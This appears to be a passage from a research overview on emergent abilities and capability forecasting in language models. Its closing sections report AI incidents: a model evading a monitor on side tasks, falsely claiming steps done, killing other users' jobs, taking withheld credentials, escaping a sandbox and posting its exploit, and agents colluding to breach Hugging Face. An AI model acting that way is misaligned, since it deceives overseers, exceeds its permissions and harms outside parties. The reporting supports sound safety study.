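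A developer who knew the trend in accuracy per token and that the job took ten tokens could have calculated the rise beforehand. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post on the mirage paper, explains why this is often impossible. It compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jump height increases steadily with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Everyone knows to measure height for a hurdle, but one bad step can ruin a long piece of reasoning, and people often don't know how to divide such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. So a developer may predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which problems it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

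The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks abrupt under a pass-or-fail score but gradual under a finer one. For planning, it seems more useful to ask whether anyone was tracking the finer score before the larger model existed.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another exam, and measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The mirage explanation does not easily account for this, since the Brier score is the metric that smoothed LaMDA's curves.

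*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a different kind of counterexample to the claim that emergence is always an artefact. It describes a retrieval task that a Transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Below that number, there is no partial ability for a better metric to reveal. The task is artificial, and it is unclear how many useful abilities have such a hard minimum, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim.

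Two recent overviews take a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and that nobody yet knows in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, prompt or data subset changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. Few of the entries in the 2022 catalogue had been checked in all these ways.

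### Two hundred runs at each size

Both sides of this dispute usually drew their curves through one trained model per size. But training involves chance, because a number called the seed determines the random values at which the parameters start and the random order in which the data are presented. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens when only the seed changes.

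Researchers trained small Transformers, 200 at each model size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers, which requires a general method of addition and not just familiarity with the training lengths. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster.

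Random variation between training runs can make a gradual trend look like a sudden leap. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 per cent at the next, and that a successful run scores 90 per cent while a failed one scores zero. The average score rises from 27 to 54 per cent, but a developer who trains only one model at each size doesn't see that average. The developer has a 42 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like emergence, and a 12 per cent chance of seeing the ability disappear in the larger model.

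In the addition experiment, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Successful runs first appeared suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, so there was also a real threshold, but most runs at that size still failed. A researcher who did only one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

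To check whether exact matching had produced the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. The clusters remained. They therefore disagree with both camps. In their view, the jumps are real in the sense that a given model has either learned the method or not, but a jump doesn't necessarily mark the size at which models become able to learn it.

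Their experiment on grammar is more worrying, because it suggests that a model can learn the wrong rule without a tester noticing. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the second rule turns into a question beginning "Doesn't my unicorn who sing". With three layers, models scored around 70 per cent on such sentences. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. Models following either rule get nearly everything right on sentences like those in training, so a tester who had only such sentences could not say which rule a model had learned.

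Making a network larger can make it less likely to learn a task. This happened in a counting task over a certain range of widths, although the runs that did succeed kept getting better as width increased.

It would cost far too much to repeat this with large language models, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. Then they trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 restarts of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into a group near zero and a group at 25 per cent or more, and above 20 per cent they all scored around chance or better. The larger model reached that level consistently with the 10 per cent mixture. (The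 main text gives 80 restarts for the larger model too, while the appendix gives 20.)

This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. All the restarts shared the rest of a trained network, so they were not independent training runs. The models that scored near zero had also failed at a fairly basic task, answering in the multiple-choice format. The experiment shows that a score on a well-known benchmark can depend on the seed, but it provides little evidence about whether knowledge of law or medicine does.

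One of their findings agrees with what Ganguli and colleagues said in 2022. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while the loss on MMLU questions fell into irregular clusters. Two runs with almost the same training loss could therefore differ in what they had learned to do.

### Learning where to look

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens inside models when an ability appears. It uses Pythia, a public set of language models with copies saved at 154 points in each training run, and covers five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

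In one task the model sees a sequence of numbers, then sees most of it again, and has to supply the next number. All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned it at quite different points in training, with larger models learning earlier on average. The measure here was continuous. It was the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and it stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Those copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the jump took less than 1 per cent of training.

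The researchers traced the leap to attention, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier tokens a prediction draws on. A model has many attention heads, which each spread weight over the earlier tokens. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread this weight almost evenly. Afterwards, some concentrated it on the previous token and others on the token to copy, and the model needed both patterns to continue the sequence.

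To test whether the attention patterns caused the leap, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the version of the model just after the leap into the version just before it, leaving all other parameters unchanged. Changing 16 heads was enough for the earlier version to recover most of the missing performance. This suggests that the rest of the network could already nearly do the task, and that the model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They found the same thing in other elementary tasks, such as completing a pattern or working out who received something in a sentence that names two people.

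Artificial tasks suggested why the search takes so long. In one of them, each digit of the output depended on a few hidden positions in a string of ones and zeros. With 16-digit strings, small Transformers made no visible progress for long stretches, then the loss dropped suddenly as they learned the rule for one output digit. With 32 digits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the simplest patterns. The models learned the 16-digit task almost at once when the researchers nudged attention towards the correct positions. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each is another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger models learn sooner and more reliably.

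These models are tiny. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 has almost 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study, or about 120 times as many counting only those active for a single token. The abilities studied are elementary, and the experiments stop at pretraining, whereas developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more complex skills.

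Larger models learned each skill more reliably, so luck may hardly matter for simple skills at the frontier. But a frontier model also has skills that it can only just learn, and luck may affect those as it affects a 14-million-parameter model learning to repeat a list. Nobody has published the repeated training runs that would settle the question, and at current prices perhaps nobody will. A developer who gets one surprising result from one large run can't tell how much of it is due to size.

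### Abilities nobody tested

The 2022 claim that new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow holds only in part. Much of the seemingly sudden improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic was visible beforehand in smaller models if their answers were scored finely enough. When a task requires a completely correct answer, the success rate can still rise steeply, and predicting that rise depends on knowing which smaller steps to measure. Near the limit of what a model can learn, a single training run may also either produce the ability or fail to.

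Better scoring and repeated runs don't reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues note that developers do not explicitly include few-shot tasks in pretraining and that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks models can perform. Ganguli and colleagues make the same point about inputs. A language model accepts any text, so some of its behaviour stays unknown until someone enters the input that triggers it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that suitable inputs could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

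The researchers also tested language models as recommendation systems, which developers did not typically use them for. Larger models did better, even though the models had very little relevant training data. The improvement may have been quite smooth, but it was unexpected because nobody had plotted performance on this task against model size.

A model's measured abilities also depend on how it is prompted. Wei and colleagues report that telling a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Before anyone tried this, a tester could have run a large model through every reasoning benchmark with ordinary prompts and recorded scores well below what it could achieve. The higher scores required no change to the model, so people can discover unexpected abilities long after training ends, and a user may be the first to do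 so.

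## How well can abilities be forecast before a training run?

A developer who wants to make a promise about a model before training it needs evidence from smaller models. The promise might be an evaluation target, such as 80 per cent on a named pharmacy exam. It might also concern a capability threshold, which is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Without a forecast, the target is a guess, and the developer learns that a model has crossed the threshold only after building it.

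How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the decision. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that even a small error in predicting a large model's score may be too large for choosing between two training datasets. Overestimating both results by three points leaves the better dataset ahead, but one-point errors in opposite directions may lead the forecaster to pick the wrong one. If the decision depends on whether a score will reach a threshold, the range around the forecast matters. A forecast of 35 to 45 per cent is useful if the threshold is 60 per cent but nearly useless if it is 42. Published ranges may also be too narrow. In a simulation described in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95 per cent intervals had a joint coverage of only 61 per cent for models larger than those used in the fit.

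A useful extrapolation should also be recorded before the result is known, extend well beyond the models it was based on, and be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. Few published forecasts do all of this.

### From loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster fits a scaling law to small models and reads off the loss of the large one, preferably the loss on the test's correct answers and not on general text. The forecaster then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, fitted to models for which both numbers are known:

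accuracy = *g* + (*m* − *g*) / (1 + exp(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *L* is the loss, *g* is the score from guessing, *m* is the highest score the curve allows, *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint and *k* is the steepness. As an illustration, with invented values, take a test on which guessing scores zero and a perfect score is possible:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(40(*L* − 0.70)))

A developer who forecasts a loss of 0.75 will expect an accuracy of 12 per cent. If the loss turns out to be 0.70, the model will score 50 per cent. An error of only 7 per cent in the loss forecast therefore produces an error of 38 points in the accuracy forecast. Near the middle of this curve, each 0.01 reduction in loss raises accuracy by about 10 points.

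At the flat end of the curve, models with a loss of 0.85 or more get at most about one question in 400 right, so a tester can't learn much from their scores about where the curve will start to rise. If the midpoint were 0.60 instead of 0.70, these small models would still score about zero, but the model with a loss of 0.70 would score 2 per cent instead of 50.

One solution is to extrapolate a "soft" score, such as the probability of each answer, and convert it to accuracy with a curve fitted to an outside pool of models. Marin, a team that develops models openly, does this for its Delphi series, according to the information page for one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. In the Delphi series, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probabilities improve smoothly. The curve is only right if the new model turns better probabilities into correct answers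 in the same way as the models in the pool.

### Predictions made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast the performance of a large commercial model. OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a term for irreducible loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. In the report's chart, GPT-4's actual loss falls almost exactly on the predicted curve. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the report does not give the model's size or training compute.

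OpenAI also forecast an ability, the writing of short Python programs in a benchmark called HumanEval. It used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α*C*^−*k*

*C* is training compute, and α and *k* are positive constants. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

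This was a real forecast, registered before training ended, but it left out the problems most likely to reveal a new ability. The report's section on prediction also includes no forecast for the bar exam result, which its abstract singles out. OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet without being swayed by its outcome, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

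Marin has since made a forecast that is easier to check. It preregistered the final loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train, and the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. The models used to make the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run itself. On the invented curve above, an error of 0.2 per cent would change accuracy by less than two points. According to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026), the team later preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The actual loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

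### Wrong answers also change with scale

The second step is harder. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason, based on how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. The tester starts with the probability the model gives to the correct option, among everything it could have written. The tester then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and gives the model the mark if the correct option has the largest share.

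Suppose a small model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.02 and each of the three wrong options 0.01. The correct option is the most probable, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, but it gives one wrong option 0.06 and the other two 0.01 each, so it gets the question wrong. A forecaster who had perfectly predicted the probability of the correct option would still have missed the larger model's error, because the result also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

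Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much scoring methods weaken the correlation between training compute and performance, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they considered only the probabilities of the listed options, that share fell to 40 per cent, and scoring by accuracy lowered it further. The Brier score, which had smoothed some of the sudden jumps in earlier work, did not restore the correlation. They suggest also forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which would be possible on tests with a fixed list of answers but not on open-ended questions.

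These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark's average can be steadier than its parts, but whole benchmarks are often irregular too. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved abruptly. Their standard was strict: they required results to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They also counted S-shaped improvement as irregular, and the two-step method might work for some of those tasks.

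Their examples of small changes in procedure are harder to dismiss. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a reading test, than models trained on another. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. Performance on Commonsense QA rose and fell with scale in one project's data but followed a clean trend in another's. The two projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A forecaster therefore has to check that the trend holds for the exact test and procedure in question.

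### Giving small models some help

When small models score zero, another approach is to make the test easier until they don't. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, did this by revealing part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help acted much like more compute. In simplified form, their formula is

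accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), *C* is here the logarithm of compute to base 10, and *H* is the amount of help. (The full version also allows for a minimum score and a ceiling below 100 per cent.) The researchers fit the formula to small models with various amounts of help and then set *H* to zero for the large model.

With invented values of 2, 8 and −46 for the three constants, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 0.25 per cent unaided, 12 per cent when given half of the solution and 50 per cent when given three quarters of it. The formula also gives 50 per cent for an unaided model trained with 10²³ FLOP, so three quarters of a solution raises the score as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. A forecaster can learn this equivalence from small models alone.

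The method worked well on Marin's Delphi models. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several model families, and with two harder benchmarks included, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

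The large models already existed, so these forecasts were made after the fact. The 3-point result comes from the version with a stronger model as teacher, which was tested only on the Delphi series. Half of the forecasts in the wider comparison were off by more than 4.3 points. The method also needs either a benchmark with worked solutions or a model that is already better at the task, and both may be missing for an ability that no model has yet.

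Fine-tuning can serve the same purpose, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Forecasters train small models on examples of the task, so that they begin to succeed at a smaller size than they otherwise would, and use the results to estimate how large a model must be to succeed without the extra training. But the examples may teach a small model the skill, and the forecaster wants to know whether ordinary pretraining would teach it.

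### Trends across published models

A developer without its own series of small models can use other people's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. They studied models after fine-tuning and other later training, so their results are closer to the models people use than forecasts for pretrained models are. For each of six benchmarks they drew a "capability boundary", an S-shaped curve showing the score that 98 per cent of models with a given pretraining compute should fall at or below. With 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute, the estimated attainable score is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

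The researchers tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This share measures how many models stayed under the line, not how far their scores were from it. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously.

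In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the limit estimated from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end. Training on more text may explain part of the rise, since they held only the number of parameters fixed, but a developer who relied on the early curve would still have forecast scores that were far too low.

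A boundary is in some ways more useful than a best guess for setting a capability threshold, because the worry is how good a model could become after other people fine-tune it. But the tests across time covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common. They show that a curve can remain valid for the next generation of similar models, but provide little evidence about a run larger than any before it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary.

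### How small the experiments can be

All these forecasts take less compute if the small models are very small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. Smaller models were more sensitive to the settings, with about 8 per cent of the combinations coming close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

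This helps to explain why earlier researchers found small models unreliable. The remedy takes relatively little compute, since training one model with a billion parameters uses as much as training 65,536 models with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used the method to compare two Transformer designs and reached the answer the field had settled on after nearly three years, though they knew that answer when they began.

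They are less hopeful about long extrapolations. When they fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart further out, mostly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied so much. Two invented curves show how this can happen, with *n* as the number of tenfold increases in compute:

*L* = 2.0 + 2.0 × 10^(−0.15*n*)

*L* = 1.7 + 2.3 × 10^(−0.125*n*)

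The curves differ by no more than about 0.3 per cent as *n* goes from 0 to 2, so they would be hard to tell apart with small experiments. At *n* = 6, after another ten-thousandfold increase, one gives a loss of 2.25 and the other 2.11. That gap would cover most of the S-curve in the earlier example.

The method also assumes that models with equal loss have equal ability. Lourie and colleagues argue that this holds across model designs if the pretraining data are the same, but fails when the data change. Work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in what they can do. Developers often change their data, partly to give their models new abilities, so the assumption is likely to fail when they most want a forecast.

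### Signals during a run

Forecasts get easier once training has begun. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for S-shaped scaling laws. The network can also follow trends that flatten or reverse, because it is not limited to one shape of curve.

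It is harder to predict when a model will gain an ability it does not yet have. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to do this for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues also studied. One attention head usually learns to look at the previous token before the model acquires the skill, and Howe used this as an early sign that the skill would appear.

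He trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. A rule based on training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when they acquired induction, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

Howe then published the rule before training new models. Its forecasts, each an interval 300 steps wide, were right for all 10 runs with a wider network and for 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. Later experiments showed that he had been a little lucky in which changes he tested, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. He replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, with induction expected at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, that is between steps 5,550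 and 6,800. The new rule was right for all 5 runs at a new learning rate.

He also checked for false alarms, which much work on early warnings neglects, by training models that could not acquire induction. In one artificial language, attention to the previous token was useful for something else, and the warning signal gave a false alarm in all ten of these models. Combining the signal with a measure of behaviour removed the false alarms.

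The tests were blind and Howe reports his failed predictions, so the evidence is unusually careful, but it supports a narrow claim. The models in the blind tests had two layers and learned synthetic languages. Howe also found that the precursor came first in published models with up to about a billion parameters, but each configuration had only one run, so he could not test forecasts for individual runs. He is the sole author and kept the preregistrations in his own public repository. The paper names no journal or conference and reports no replication by another group.

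Howe lists the method's use on frontier models as not established. Most of the abilities that cause worry have no known precursor, and a laboratory that trains one enormous model has no matching runs in which the ability is blocked. Even if the method did work on frontier models, the warning would come about five sixths of the way to the ability. That might be early enough to pause a run, but it would not help a developer decide whether to start one.

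### What a developer could promise now

A developer who keeps the recipe unchanged and runs careful small experiments can forecast a large run's final loss well enough to commit to a number. Average scores over many benchmarks are a reasonable second choice for a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that found clearer trends in such averages than in single tasks, though an average can hide a failure on the task that matters to a particular user, such as a hospital. For a single familiar benchmark, a developer could promise a range if small models can score on it, with or without help, and the range allows for errors of several points. Reinforcement learning and other later training make even this less certain, because most forecasts with a good record concern pretraining.

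Nobody has shown that they can forecast the effect of a new training recipe from experience with the old one. A developer can repeat the small experiments with the new data or method, but results from earlier large models are then less useful for predicting ability from loss. The rise in mathematics scores at a fixed model size suggests how large the error can be.

None of these methods can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, because each begins with a score, a worked solution or a known precursor. A capability threshold for breaking into computer networks, for example, needs a test of that skill which small models can partly pass. A forecast based on that test would not cover a dangerous skill that nobody had listed.

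## What has followed when abilities were discovered after training?

The experiments on sudden abilities mostly used small or obsolete models and tested harmless skills such as addition. In 2026 the surprises came from models that can break into computers. The best documented of these is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the American developer Anthropic announced in April.

### A by-product of better programming

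Mythos Preview can find flaws in widely used software and write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed, such as taking control of the machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the gains that help the model patch flaws also help it exploit them.

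The word "explicitly" does not rule out training in related skills. Developers commonly reward models for writing code that works, and understanding a program well enough to repair it is part of the work of attacking it. Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix, so outsiders can't tell how close the training came to hacking. Anthropic had also run hacking tests on earlier models, so it was already looking for this skill, though it says it did not explicitly train for it.

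Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment as a benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, states that the test left out some of Firefox's defences and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's makers had already fixed. With those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

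*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model appeared, no public benchmark of exploit-writing was hard enough for it. Two new ones followed within weeks. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. In CyberGym, an older test, a model only has to reproduce a known flaw from a description.

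| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: exploiting the intended flaw | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| ExploitBench: running the attacker's code in V8 | 0% | 51% |

The gain was moderate for reproducing flaws and very large for exploiting them.

Most of these figures come from tests that Anthropic ran. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat a developer's release documents as advertising to customers and investors, and criticises a commentator for repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview with little analysis. That suspicion is fair, but outsiders have broadly confirmed the findings. ExploitBench's creators verified the results Anthropic sent them, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluations and found an improvement on earlier models.

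Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. The model thus acquired a stated purpose after training, once Anthropic knew what it could do. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy, which had set capability thresholds beforehand, did not require it to limit the release. The dangers it assessed under the policy were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it dealt with hacking separately.

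### What a day of testing missed

Anthropic saw signs of strong general ability in the model during training and was worried enough to add a step before using it internally. With earlier models, staff could use a new version in their coding tools as soon as it looked acceptable in tests during training. This time Anthropic kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. Among other things, the team tried to get the model to steal its own parameters and replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers.

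The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals. But it found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and that the model sometimes claimed to have done steps it had skipped. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

The worst behaviour was discovered afterwards. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it also ended every other user's similar jobs. It also searched the memory of running programs and obtained passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In one test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computer, and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then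 posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the team missed this. Its automated tester can't easily imitate the long working sessions in which this behaviour occurs, and the team had only a day, which encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Some of the behaviour was also extremely rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At that rate, a team that checks 10,000 transcripts has at most a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

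Anthropic still thinks the day of testing was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. But it admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. These versions looked safer than Opus 4.6 on tests of what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic attributes the added risk to their greater ability, and to the harder work and looser supervision that people give a capable model. An accurate forecast of ability would therefore have been useful, even though the problem was how the models behaved.

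### Was the jump foreseeable?

Anthropic says the model's gains were above the company's previous trend. It measures the trend with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic adds private tests, so its numbers are not comparable with Epoch's. It fits one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores of its best models since, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen.

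The range is so wide partly because a recent date leaves very few models for the later line, so its slope depends heavily on timing. For example, a rise of 8 points works out to 48 points a year if it takes two months, but only 24 if it takes four. Anthropic also warns that the error bars are quite large because few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a steadier figure. The old trend rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months early. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error, so the jump had not yet become a faster trend.

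Others doubt that the jump was even that large. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive gain, though his chart gives at least one older model a score that differs from Epoch's. Over a longer period, Epoch's figures show little change of pace. The best public score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to Epoch's trend of 14 or 15 points a year. Anthropic's jump and the steady industry pace could both be real, because one company can get five months ahead of its own trend while the industry's best score stays close to the industry trend.

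Another well-known chart, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, can't resolve the question. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled human. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Many people online reacted to the chart with alarm, which Gary Marcus argued was unjustified in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

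A general index would not have shown whether the next model could write exploits, but there were separate trends for hacking. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money models could steal in simulations by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The amount doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months for models since then. Anyone following that trend would have expected models to be able to steal much more by the spring. The AI Security Institute likewise says that performance on hacking tasks was already improving rapidly.

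Anthropic also had a graded test that could have provided a hint. It runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash each time, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest tiers roughly 250 to 275 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest tiers 595 times and tier 5 ten times. The first tier 5 results thus appeared when lower-tier results had a little more than doubled, which resembles the steep rise in fully correct ten-token answers. Before the new model existed, a forecaster could have inferred from the lower tiers that complete exploits might be near, but not how many to expect or when.

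The cause would have been even harder to foresee. Anthropic attributes the bend in its curve to particular advances that its human researchers made and that it keeps secret. The effect of such new methods is the hardest thing to forecast from earlier models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

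OpenAI was deliberately measuring hacking skill, but the agents unexpectedly cooperated and went outside the test. METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, they were pursuing a goal by means that OpenAI had not allowed.

Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a related worry that models trained with reinforcement learning get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and may bypass safeguards if that raises their score. Giving a model a precise target does not remove this danger, and may add to it if the score leaves out important limits.

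Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies paused some training while they investigated such incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

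### A shelved release and worried staff

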